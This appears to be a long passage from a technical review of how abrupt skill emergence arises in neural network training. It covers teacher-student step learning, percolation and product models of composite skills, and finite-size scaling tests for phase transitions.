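Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that sharp steps of this kind can add up to a power law. They studied a student network that learns from a teacher network with P hidden units. The input consists of d random numbers, and each teacher unit responds to its own direction in the input space, at right angles to the other units' directions. The activation function makes these directions hard to find.

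A student unit starts in a random direction, so its squared overlap z² with any given teacher direction is about 1/d. For the simplest allowed activation function, z at first grows at a rate proportional to z³, so 1/z² falls linearly with time. With d = 1,000, this quantity starts near 1,000 and is still near 500 halfway through the waiting time, when z² is only 0.002. Reaching z² = 0.1 takes 99% of the waiting time, and the final approach is short by comparison.

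Ren and colleagues show that each teacher unit has its own learning time. Until just before that time, the student has made almost no progress on the unit, and just after it, the student has learned both the unit's direction and its strength. As d grows, this transition becomes vanishingly short relative to the learning time. Unlike the logistic model, this one has a true jump in the large-system limit without the initial overlap being set small by hand, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space already has a small overlap with any given direction.

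If the teacher's pth unit has an output weight proportional to p^(−β), with β above ½, its learning time grows as p^β. Its contribution to the loss scales as p^(−2β). By time t the student has learned about t^(1/β) units, so the remaining loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the student runs out of hidden units. For β = 1, the loss falls as 1/t.

The earlier models rule out interference between skills, by assumption in Michaud and colleagues' model and by the choice of skill functions in Nam and colleagues'. In Ren and colleagues' network, several teacher units can attract the same student unit, so they had to prove that learning one teacher unit hardly disturbs the learning of the rest. This is partly because a teacher unit no longer contributes to the error once the student has learned it, and so stops affecting how the others are learned.

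However, the theorem requires the number of inputs d to be at least of order Δ⁻⁸, where Δ sets the relative width of the window. Taken literally, a Δ of 10% would need about 100 million inputs. The steps may well be sharp in much smaller networks, but the theorem doesn't cover those networks.

### Looking for the steps in language models

None of this establishes that a language model's loss is made of steps. Michaud and colleagues looked for steps in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and about 10 million tokens of text. The average loss of the first six models fell as a power of model size, with exponent 0.083. The seventh did not fit the trend, and they left it out.

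They then plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. For some tokens, the loss fell at one particular size, as expected if predicting the token takes a single skill. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. This could be because predicting most tokens takes many skills, or because there are no discrete skills at all. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The tokens with a single drop don't settle the question either, because they trained only one model of each size, so a drop could be noise.

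The losses in Pythia also do not form two separate groups, unlike those in the parity task, where a subtask is either solved or not. Losses near zero are the most common and become more common as models grow, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits account for most of the average.

In a further test, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar directions if it trained on them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank to the power −1.08, given the exponent α of 0.083. The measured power was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with values of α from about 0.04 to 0.44, which imply very different scaling.

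In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split up the loss in a second way, by direction of movement in the weights over training. A training step moves the weights in many directions at once, and the resulting change in loss is approximately a sum of contributions, one per direction. For each token, they kept a running total of the contributions from each of a few dozen directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly. They then grouped tokens whose totals, plotted over training, had similar shapes.

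They tried it first on a three-layer transformer that learns to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, which the model learns at different times, but did not isolate the digits that require a carry. Even in the purest group, only 51% of tokens required a carry. When they split the loss by direction, the purest group reached 97%. So averaging can hide a skill even in a single token's loss curve, if that token also depends on other skills.

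The second model had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one group of tokens that fitted a simple grammatical description. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction dropped suddenly, while its ordinary loss declined smoothly.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues define its start as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and they call it hidden if it comes after the overall loss has levelled off. In the addition model, 36% of groups had a hidden breakthrough when the loss was split by direction, and none did with ordinary loss curves. But even a very gentle curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so this percentage reflects the timing of the drops and doesn't measure how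 steep they are.

The selection of tokens also matters. For each direction, they discarded the tokens whose loss that direction had increased, about half of them in both models. They consider the best choice of directions an open question, since a single direction may still mix several skills. The method also needs the weights at very frequent intervals, every 20 training steps in the addition experiment, which may not be feasible for large models.

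## What happens when a task needs several skills at once?

In the models of Michaud et al. and Nam et al., each sample needs only one skill, so the gains from different skills add up. When a task needs several skills at once, learning one of them may bring no visible success until the others are learned too. There are two mathematical accounts of such tasks. In one, the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each skill right. In the other, each skill is a link between two facts, and the network succeeds once enough links form one connected group. The two can produce similar curves, but only the second has a true transition.

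### Drawing a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how abilities combine multiplicatively in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight combinations: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. A small blue triangle therefore differs from every training image in at least two properties.

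The network got shapes and sizes roughly right by the 4th pass through the data, but until about the 10th it painted nearly everything red, the most common colour. By about the 20th pass it could use blue in new combinations one step away from the training images. It couldn't draw small blue triangles until around the 40th pass, when its score on them rose suddenly.

The score was the product of three probabilities, each given by a classifier for one property of the image. When Okawa and colleagues combined the same probabilities additively, progress looked smooth, so the product rule is part of the scoring rather than a finding of the experiment. The experiment did show that colour was the bottleneck, and that "painting things blue" was not a single skill, because the network could do it for some new objects about 20 passes before it could do it for small triangles.

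### The slowest skill sets the onset

Suppose the chance of getting skill i right after t training steps is

p_i = 1/(1 + exp(−(t − t_i)/25)),

an S-shaped curve that takes 110 steps to go from 10% to 90%. Let the half-way points t_i be 100 steps for shape, 200 for size and 500 for colour.

| Step | Shape | Size | Colour | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 50% | about 0 | about 0 | 49% |
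| 300 | 100% | 98% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 66% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 67% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 600 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

The product almost exactly matches the curve for colour, the slowest skill. It doesn't show the two earlier gains, but it rises no more steeply than the colour curve. The average shows the earlier gains and still climbs from 67% to 99% when the network learns colour.

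Multiplication makes the rise steeper only if several skills are learned at about the same time, and then only slightly. If all three half-way points were at step 500, the product would take 87 steps to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 110 for a single skill. With any number of such skills, it would take at least 77.

Okawa and colleagues also give a simpler model, in which a network learns each of n skills with probability p at every step and never forgets it. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is

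(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

They describe the curves for larger n as much sharper, but the rise is sharper only relative to the wait before it, as with exact match on longer answers. With p = 1%, the chance of having a single skill goes from 10% to 90% between about steps 10 and 229, which takes 219 steps. The chance of having all ten skills makes the same rise between about steps 157 and 454, which takes 297 steps.

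Using a product also assumes that the network has learned the skills the experimenter has in mind. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues chose training images in which colour and size always changed together. The network then drew small triangles when they asked for circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this.

### Skills as links

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach. Suppose a network has read that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic and that a lawyer can walk. Since lawyers and men share a property, the network might infer that a lawyer can also be stoic. If it has only read about telephones ringing, it has no such reason to infer that a lawyer can ring.

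We can draw this as a bipartite graph, with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a line for each pair the network has read. A chain of three lines joins "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man", but no chain joins "lawyer" to "ring". If the network can follow chains of any length, it can infer every pair within a connected group.

The size of the groups depends on the number of lines. Let there be E entities and K properties, with each possible line present with probability p. An entity has about pK lines, and each leads to a property that has lines to about pE other entities. One round trip therefore leads from one entity to about p²EK others. If this number is below 1, the chains die out and all groups are small. If it is above 1, they keep growing until they reach a sizeable share of the graph. The threshold is at

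p = 1/√(EK),

or √(EK) lines in total. Physicists call this percolation, and the large group is the giant component.

An entity lies outside the giant component if none of its lines leads into it, and the same is true of a property. In a very large graph, the shares of entities and properties inside it, S_E and S_K, therefore satisfy

S_E = 1 − exp(−pK·S_K) and S_K = 1 − exp(−pE·S_E).

The table solves these equations for 20 properties per entity, the ratio in the main experiment.

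| Lines, relative to the threshold | Entities inside | Properties inside | Pairs the network can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

This is a second-order transition. The size of the giant component has a kink at the threshold, where it starts to grow from zero in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The share of pairs starts more gently, as the square of that distance, because both the entity and the property must be in the giant component. It then rises slowly, reaching 90% only when the number of lines is more than ten times the threshold.

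Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney also use random graphs in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), with skills that build on prerequisite skills. They derive a sharp rise in success at a model size that depends on the task.

### Why a product has no threshold

A product of finitely many smooth curves is smooth. Its slope is a finite sum of terms, each the slope of one factor multiplied by the other factors, so the product can have a kink only where one of the factors does. A task that needs three smoothly improving skills therefore has no transition even in the large-system limit, because it still has only three factors. Smooth factors can produce a true jump only if their number is unlimited, as when the length of an answer goes to infinity.

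The giant component's share of the graph has a kink at the threshold, however smoothly the probability of each line increases. In an infinite graph, that share is exactly zero up to the threshold and positive above it.

In a finite graph this curve is smooth too, and *Manifold Percolation* (2025) describes it as sigmoid-like. According to *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026), the largest group in a random graph with n nodes has about log n nodes below the threshold, n^(2/3) at the threshold and a fixed share of n above it. That share is proportional to the distance above the threshold, so the group's size exceeds n^(2/3) nodes at a relative distance of about n^(−1/3). We can therefore estimate that the kink is smoothed over roughly 10% of the threshold value for 1,000 nodes and 1% for a million.

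### A transformer learns an artificial language

Lubana and colleagues tested their model on an artificial language. A grammar generates a pattern of word types, such as adjective, subject, verb and object, and a program then fills the pattern with made-up words. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 descriptive properties, divided into ten classes, and its rules allow an entity to have only properties of its own class. The training data contain just 15% of the valid entity-property pairs.

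A two-layer transformer learned to write sentences freely, to put shuffled sentences back in order, and to write sentences containing given words. It saw new sentences at every step, so training time and the amount of data increased together.

The network learned the grammar within about 1,000 steps. It then suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its score on this went from almost zero to perfect. Its score on descriptive properties stayed near 10%, which is chance with ten classes, until about 10,000 steps. That score then rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training time and reached 30–35%.

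Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network that only memorised pairs would reach 20% at best. This estimate isn't decisive for freely written sentences, because a network could pass every check by writing only pairs it had memorised. More convincingly, they found that the network assigned almost the same probability to sentences with valid but unseen pairs as to sentences like those in training, while sentences with properties from the wrong class became very unlikely.

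They argue for calling an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together because the network has acquired a structure the tasks share. Unscrambling and conditional writing in the language fit this definition, since both improved shortly after the network learned each set of rules.

### Testing the square root

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,025 lines, or 0.25% of all valid pairs. Splitting the graph into ten classes doesn't change the total, because each class needs a tenth as many. Lubana and colleagues tested how the onset moves as the number of properties K grows, which should be in proportion to √K, but they did not test the threshold value itself.

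They varied K from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the onset by a factor of 1.6. They then divided each curve's time axis by a power of K and looked for the power that lined up the onsets. The power was about ½ for descriptive properties in free writing, with either 900 or 1,800 entities. The onset for subjects, verbs and objects did not move, which was expected because the number of verbs was fixed.

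The results for unscrambling did not fit this pattern. The onset moved as K^1.5, a 4.2-fold delay over the same range, and roughly as K² with 1,800 entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but suspect an interaction with other things the network has to learn. The power also depended on the score used to measure unscrambling. It was ½ for the rank of the valid property among the network's predictions and 2 for the log-probability of the whole sentence.

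Even the match with ½ is weaker evidence than it seems, because two features of the experiment could change the predicted power. One is the length of the chains. Lubana and colleagues note that the correspondence with percolation is exact only if the network can follow chains of unlimited length. Suppose it can follow only three lines, as from "lawyer" to "stoic". There are about p³EK such chains between a given entity and a given property, so in a large graph the share of pairs it can infer is approximately

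1 − exp(−p³EK).

This is a crossover, and its position moves as K^(2/3). The delay over the tested range would be 1.9-fold instead of 1.6-fold.

The other feature is repetition. The √K prediction assumes that reading a pair once is enough to create a line, but Lubana and colleagues assume in their estimate for a memorising network that at least four readings are needed. If exactly four are needed, the number of lines at first grows as the fourth power of training time, and the onset moves as K^(7/8), a 2.3-fold delay. They judged the alignment by eye, and for one score their first set of plots suggested a power anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The experiment shows that more properties delay the onset, but it can't easily distinguish percolation from these alternatives.

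### Does the jump survive partial credit?

Lubana and colleagues score unscrambling mainly by exact match, which they also report separately for descriptive sentences and for sentences about a subject and an object. The checks on freely written sentences are also all-or-nothing, since a sentence either obeys the rules or doesn't. Four other measures give partial credit: per-token accuracy in unscrambling, the share of the given words that the network uses, the probability of a valid property, and the log-probability of a sentence.

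Sudden changes appear in the partial-credit scores too. Per-token accuracy starts to improve as soon as the network learns the grammar, while exact match improves only later, once the network has learned the rules about subjects and verbs. The losses on individual tasks also drop at the boundaries between stages, although the total loss is much smoother. The drop in loss is small at the onset for descriptive properties, but exact match could not have produced much of the sharpness there, because most descriptive sentences have at most six tokens.

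These results make it unlikely that scoring alone caused the changes, but Lubana and colleagues do not report transition widths or vary the size of the graph to see whether the onset sharpens. The onset for descriptive properties is a change of slope, which one would expect near a second-order transition but could also see in a crossover.

### Do composite skills follow their components?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied when real language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, learn composite skills during training. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested each model about every 20 billion training tokens and counted a skill as learned at the first test where exact-match accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main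 analysis.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill appeared no earlier than its components. Both accounts predict this order, so it doesn't favour either. If two components are at 80%, their product is 64%, and the product reaches 80% only when both components are at about 89%.

The exceptions are more informative, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. In 19 cases the composite skill came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. All three involve naming a first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use single words, so the simple version may be harder than the skill the composite task needs.

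Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But the correlation fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's best score on the task.

They also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks from those of other tasks that the model represents similarly. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points. This suggests that composite tasks share something that their components lack, although part of the increase may come from having fewer tasks to predict from.

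### Does the composite score equal the product?

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives two conditions under which a model's success rate on a composite task should equal the product of its success rates on the parts. The model must solve each part as often within the composite task as it does alone, and success on one part must be independent of success on the other. Even then, the rule holds only for a single attempt. If a model solves each of two parts half the time and gets two attempts, it has a 44% chance of solving both in the same attempt, but multiplying its two-attempt scores on the separate parts gives 56%.

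Real models often score below the product. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) linked 1,200 pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first was a number in the second. Most models of the time scored less than the product of their separate scores, and in the four model families compared, the shortfall was 2 to 12 times larger for the cheaper model. Some models missed details of the first problem when a second one followed it. Some also did worse on the second problem than when it was given alone, even after solving the first correctly. These results violate the first condition, that a model solves each part as often as it does alone.

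The shortfall extends beyond maths. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tests models on tasks that combine a common-sense step with a calculation. Models scored around 80% on each step separately but 51% on the two combined. If success on one step were independent of success on the other, they would have scored about 64%. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for the others.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a far larger failure. Its tasks include transforming strings of digits, for example by moving the first digit to the end and then swapping neighbouring digits. Each skill had its own trained block of 20 input vectors, and the language model itself was left unchanged. Applying two skills in separate calls, with the intermediate result written out, worked in 88% to 100% of cases on average. Applying both in one call worked in at most 7.6%. For all 27 pairs of digit skills, on each of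 four base models, the success rate in one call was significantly below the product.

The same digit skills did combine with operations that were present during their training, with a median accuracy of 100%. But success could depend on the particular block that performed the operation. Skills trained next to particular partner blocks combined with those blocks in 98% and 95% of cases on two base models. With other blocks that performed the same operations equally well alone, the figures were 13% and 0.5%. These skills are small add-ons to models of at most 7 billion parameters, so skills learned together in ordinary pretraining may combine more easily.

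We can keep the product rule by adding a factor for the ability to combine the skills:

composite score = p₁ × p₂ × c.

For the digit skills, c is at most a few percent with one call and close to 1 with two calls. If the ability to combine skills is the slowest to develop, it determines when the composite score starts to rise, and that score can stay near zero long after both component skills are nearly perfect. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in 12 open models. Adding more worked examples of the simple tasks to a prompt usually lowered accuracy on the composite task, because the models often carried out only one of the two steps.

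None of these studies traces c while a composite score is rising. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* has the learning curves needed to do this, but it compares only the order in which components and composites appear.

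## Which signatures would tell the two mechanisms apart?

The product rule and the random graph can produce similar curves, as can a first-order transition in a small network, so we can't identify the cause from a single steep rise. The solvable models predict different results when we change the score, enlarge the system or repeat the training with other random seeds. But each of these tests can mislead, even in some systems where mathematicians know the exact answer.

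### Changing the score

Suppose a score is g(p), where p is the per-token accuracy and g is a continuous function. Small changes in p then cause only small changes in the score, so the score can jump only if p does. If g is also strictly increasing, it has a continuous inverse that recovers p from the score, so any jump in p also appears in the score.

Exact match on answers of a fixed length L meets both conditions if it equals p^L, but it can still hide a jump. If p jumps from 10% to 40%, exact match on 20-token answers jumps from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁸, and any real test would show zero before and after. A metric can hide a kink more easily. In the percolation model, the giant component's share of the graph has a kink at the threshold, but the share of pairs the network can infer starts rising there with zero slope, so it has no kink.

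The argument also assumes that the score depends on p alone. At the same per-token accuracy, exact match is higher when the wrong tokens are concentrated in a few answers. A network that suddenly switched from scattered errors to concentrated ones would show a jump in exact match but not in per-token accuracy. A switch may also not show up in the training loss, as in Cui and colleagues' attention model.

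In a finite network, neither mechanism produces a true jump, and changing the score can make either one look gradual. For the binary perceptron at equilibrium, the odds of the perfect state are exp(0.303·N·(x − 1.696)). Plotting the logarithm of these odds instead of the share of perfect students gives a straight line, even though the transition is first-order. The transition shows up only in the line's slope, which is proportional to N, so detecting it requires networks of several sizes.

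### Enlarging the system

The table shows how the transition width, divided by the position of the rise, changes as each system grows from 10 units to 1,000. (At 10 units some of these formulas are only rough.)

| System | What grows | Relative width | Change from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, loss falls as a power of model size | answer length L | constant | none |
| Exact match, loss falls exponentially with time | answer length L | 3.1/ln L | 3 times narrower |
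| Percolation | nodes n | about n^(−1/3) | 5 times narrower |
| Binary perceptron, one dataset, high noise | weights N | 8.5/N | 100 times narrower |

The first and last rows are easy to tell apart, but the middle two are not. Between 10 and 40 tokens, the relative width of the exact-match curve shrinks to 0.62 times its initial value. Under percolation, quadrupling the number of nodes would shrink the relative width of the transition to 0.63 times its initial value.

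Mathematicians who study random graphs know the exact-match curve in another form. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024), a survey, considers n nodes in which each pair has a link with probability p. A given node has no link with probability of about exp(−pn), so the probability that every node has at least one is about

exp(−n·exp(−pn)).

This is the exact-match formula for exponentially decaying errors, with nodes in place of tokens. Such a threshold is sharp in the survey's terms, because its width becomes negligible relative to its position as n grows. The threshold for containing a triangle is coarse. With p = c/n, the probability of at least one triangle in a large graph is 1 − exp(−c³/6). This probability rises from 10% to 90% as c goes from 0.86 to 2.4, and this range of c does not change as n grows.

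So a sharp threshold doesn't show that the parts of a system act together. When links are added to a random graph one by one, the link that reaches the last isolated node almost always connects the whole graph too. The threshold for this seemingly collective property is therefore the threshold for meeting n separate conditions, that each of the n nodes has at least one link.

The answer depends on which measure of size we increase, so we have to choose it before looking at the curves. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a variable that enlarges the task within one family and leaves everything else fixed. They reject the number of parameters, because a larger network is a different learner. For addition modulo a prime, they vary the prime and keep the network the same. They acknowledge that this works only over a limited range, because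 a large enough prime would exceed the network's capacity.

The published jumps in language models are plotted against model size. Model size is therefore the control parameter and cannot also serve as the system size. A test of the jump's width would need another variable for the system size, such as the length of the answer or the number of facts the task draws on.

Random training data can also hide how fast a transition narrows, as in the binary perceptron at a fixed temperature. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) explains this effect for problems made of random constraints. If a fixed share of the constraints has no effect on the outcome, their number varies by about √N from one problem to the next, which blurs the threshold's position by at least N^(−1/2).

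The limit does not apply everywhere. Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *Distribution of the threshold for the symmetric perceptron*, studied a perceptron whose N binary weights must keep its weighted sum close to zero on every random input. They proved that the number of inputs at which this becomes impossible varies between random draws by only a constant amount, whatever N is, so the width in inputs per weight is of order 1/N. Presumably the limit doesn't apply here because every input constrains every weight.

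### The finite-size scaling formula

Finite-size scaling combines the width and position of the curves into one formula. We can derive it from the second-order energy, s(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, and the probability exp(−Λs(m)). If we write m as y/Λ^(1/4), the exponent becomes

−(r√Λ/2)·y² − (u/4)·y⁴.

The control parameter r and the size Λ now appear only in the combination r√Λ. The typical magnitude of m is therefore Λ^(−1/4) times some function of r√Λ. If we multiply the horizontal axis by √Λ and the vertical axis by Λ^(1/4), the curves for all sizes coincide, which physicists call a data collapse.

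The general formula, for a control parameter λ with its threshold at λ_c and a system of size N, is

m = N^(−β/ν) · F((λ − λ_c)·N^(1/ν)).

The width shrinks as N^(−1/ν), and in an infinite system the order parameter grows above the threshold in proportion to (λ − λ_c)^β. In the example, with Λ as the size, ν is 2 and β is ½. For percolation, ν is 3 and β is 1, so the formula predicts that the largest group's share at the threshold shrinks as n^(−1/3), which agrees with its size of about n^(2/3) nodes. In the binary perceptron at high noise, ν is 1, and β is 0 because the share of perfect students has no factor in front.

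Zhao writes the formula for a score instead of an order parameter, drops the factor in front, and adds a correction proportional to N^(−ω), which fades as the system grows. (Zhao later writes the width as N^(−ν), but the formula implies N^(−1/ν).) He calls an ability a candidate for emergence if its curve is smooth at every finite size but approaches a sharp curve as the system grows. At the threshold, a finite curve still passes through intermediate values, so its largest gap from the sharp curve doesn't shrink to zero. The range where the gap is large does shrink, and Zhao proposes to measure that range.

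If the loss falls exponentially, the exact-match score approaches a step as answers get longer, so it is also a candidate by this definition. Zhao accepts that a sharp limit doesn't prove a new mechanism and adds further checks: trying a continuous score, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking for internal quantities that change before the score does. Researchers should also score easy and hard questions separately. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and as a model grows, its score falls from 60% to 40% on the easy ones and rises from zero to 20% on the hard ones. The average stays at 30%. If the next model scores 80% and 60%, the average jumps to 70%, although the score on the hard questions had been rising all along.

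For the strongest evidence, Zhao wants interventions. Disabling the proposed mechanism should remove the ability, and restoring it should bring the ability back.

A data collapse can occur without a transition. If the per-token loss falls as a power of model size, with exponent a, exact match on answers of length L depends only on the model size divided by L^(1/a). The curves for all answer lengths then coincide when plotted against this ratio, but they don't narrow around a fixed threshold as they would in a transition. For the same reason, lining up the onsets, as Lubana and colleagues did, doesn't show whether the onset sharpens.

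Using the wrong formula for how a transition's position shifts with size can also give misleading results. Mueller, Johnston and Janke (2014), in *Multicanonical analysis of the plaquette-only gonihedric Ising model and its dual*, studied a model magnet with a strong first-order transition. Earlier simulations had given values from 0.50 to 0.548 for its inverse transition temperature. The usual formula assumes a fixed number of equally good ordered states, but in this magnet the number grows exponentially with L, here the length of a side. The transition in a finite magnet therefore shifts by an amount proportional to 1/L² instead of 1/L³. With the corrected formula, simulations of three versions of the system agreed on 0.5513. A neural network can also have many equivalent solutions, for instance because its hidden units are interchangeable, so a fit that assumes the standard shift could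 put the threshold in the wrong place.

### Predicting long answers from single tokens

If exact match alone causes the steep rise, we should be able to predict the curve for every answer length from the per-token accuracy p. We measure p at each model size, compute p⁵, p¹⁰ and p²⁰, and compare them with the measured scores for answers of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, without fitting any parameters. Equivalently, the Lth root of the exact-match curve for answers of L tokens should be the same curve for every L.

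Passing this test doesn't rule out a loss transition. If the per-token accuracy p itself jumps from 50% to 99%, exact match on ten-token answers jumps from 0.1% to 90%, as p¹⁰ predicts. The test shows only that exact match contains no information beyond the per-token curve, so we still have to check whether that curve is smooth.

Failing the test doesn't show that there is a transition either. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on chains of up to 20 dependent software tasks and compares the results with their scores on the same tasks alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single tasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps that matter for it, so some mistakes don't affect the score. Across a larger set of results, the predicted success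 rate for chains of two was 84.4% and the measured rate was 84.3%, but they matched only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the measured rate was 74.4%.

Accuracy per step can also change along the chain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running sum. If accuracy stayed at 99% per step, the chance of making no errors would stay above one half for 68 steps. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. First-turn accuracy is a poor predictor of later accuracy partly because the sum starts at zero, so the models have nothing to add yet.

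Sinha and colleagues then edited the earlier answers in the conversation. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason step by step before answering.

The predicted exact-match rate therefore depends on which per-step accuracy is used. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 80% afterwards. It completes 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). But its average accuracy over those steps is 95%, which would give a prediction of only 8% (0.95⁵⁰). A fair test has to measure accuracy on steps where every earlier step was correct, because exact match is already zero after a mistake. If the task allows corrections, the product of per-step accuracies isn't the right prediction,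 so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline.

If the loss at each step is measured given the question and the correct earlier steps, exact match under sampling equals exp(−S) for any model, where S is the total loss on the question. Confirming this is therefore not evidence for either mechanism. The test is informative only if it predicts exact match from rates measured on other tasks or shorter answers, or from a single average rate. An average rate gives too low a prediction when questions differ in difficulty, because the average of exp(−S) is then greater than exp(−average S).

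### Two groups of runs

At a first-order transition, two states are equally likely. If we train many networks at the threshold with different random seeds, and they reach equilibrium, their order parameters should form two groups with almost nothing between them. For the binary perceptron at high noise, the groups are at overlaps of 0.58 and 1. At a second-order transition or a crossover, we expect one group, which spreads out and moves continuously. (If the energy is symmetric, there are two groups at +m and −m beyond a second-order transition, but they have the same loss and separate gradually from zero.)

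The gap should also become emptier as the system grows. In the perceptron, the barrier between the two states is 0.055 per weight, so with N weights a student on top of the barrier is exp(−0.055·N) times as likely as one in either valley. This ratio is 6% for 50 weights, 0.4% for 100 and 0.002% for 200.

The range in which both groups appear also shrinks. *Finite size scaling of the balls in boxes model* finds that its width is inversely proportional to the system's size, and that only one peak remains outside it. For a perceptron with 10,000 weights, we would have to set x to within about 0.001 to see both groups at equilibrium. In practice, networks that get stuck in the old state can make two groups visible over a much wider range. The share of runs in each group then depends on how training started, so we can't use that share to find the threshold.

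Two peaks can also appear without a first-order transition. Jin, Sen and Sandvik (2011), in *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model*, simulated the four-state Potts model, a grid of atoms that can each be in one of four states. Its transition is known rigorously to be continuous, yet both the energy and the order parameter had two peaks on grids of 128 and 256 atoms per side. In a related magnet, an earlier study had taken two energy peaks as proof of a first-order transition at coupling ratios up to 0.9, but Jin and colleagues found that the transition is first-order only below about 0.67. *Critical behavior of O(2)xO(N) symmetric models* warns that two peaks at a few sizes are not enough to establish a first-order transition, because in a continuous transition they merge in the large-system limit.

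The linear-attention networks that Lavie and colleagues trained formed two groups with different losses, although the theory predicts no first-order transition for them. In the theory, the single valley splits into two as the amount of data increases, and one has a lower loss than the other. So a learner can get stuck in the higher-loss valley even where the best state changes smoothly.

Differences in timing can also split runs into groups. If every run improves steeply but at a slightly different step, a snapshot taken midway will show some networks that have learned the task and some that have not.

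The score can make a single group of networks look like two. If the log-odds of success are normally distributed across seeds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, then 23% of networks score below 10%, 23% score above 90%, and only 11% score between 40% and 60%. An empty gap between groups would remain after any continuous, strictly increasing transformation of the score, but a shallow dip might disappear. Looking for groups in the loss or the order parameter is therefore safer.

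### Hysteresis

A first-order transition should also show hysteresis. We can train a network on a small dataset, add data in steps and continue training each time, then remove the data in steps, again training after each change. If two states compete, the loss drops at one dataset size as we add data and rises at a smaller size as we remove it.

A network that learns slowly can produce the same loop without competing states, because it lags behind every change. Waiting longer at each step should shrink that loop. With competing states, the time needed to cross the barrier between them grows exponentially with the network's size, so longer waits hardly change the loop in a large network. In a small network, long enough waits close both kinds of loop.

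On the way down, the test works only if something, such as noise or weight decay, can push the network back towards the old state. A network that fits all its training examples also fits any subset of them, so without noise or weight decay it will keep what it has learned when we remove examples, regardless of the type of transition.

### Growing fluctuations

For large Λ, the variance of the order parameter around the bottom of a valley is about 1/(Λ·s″), where s″ is the curvature of the energy there. This variance usually falls as the system grows, so physicists multiply it by the system's size and call the result the susceptibility. At a second-order transition, the curvature goes to zero and the susceptibility diverges.

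With u = 1 in the energy formula, the susceptibility at r = 0 grows as 0.68·√Λ. At a first-order transition it grows faster, in proportion to the size, because the order parameter varies between two separate values. Mueller and colleagues derive this by assuming that the system switches instantly between two states and ignoring fluctuations within each. If a share W of the runs is in one state and the states differ by D, the variance is W(1 − W)D², which is at most D²/4. For the perceptron's overlap, this maximum is 0.044, so the susceptibility peaks at about 4 with 100 weights and 44 with 1,000. In a crossover, the curvature never reaches zero, so the peak levels off as the size grows.

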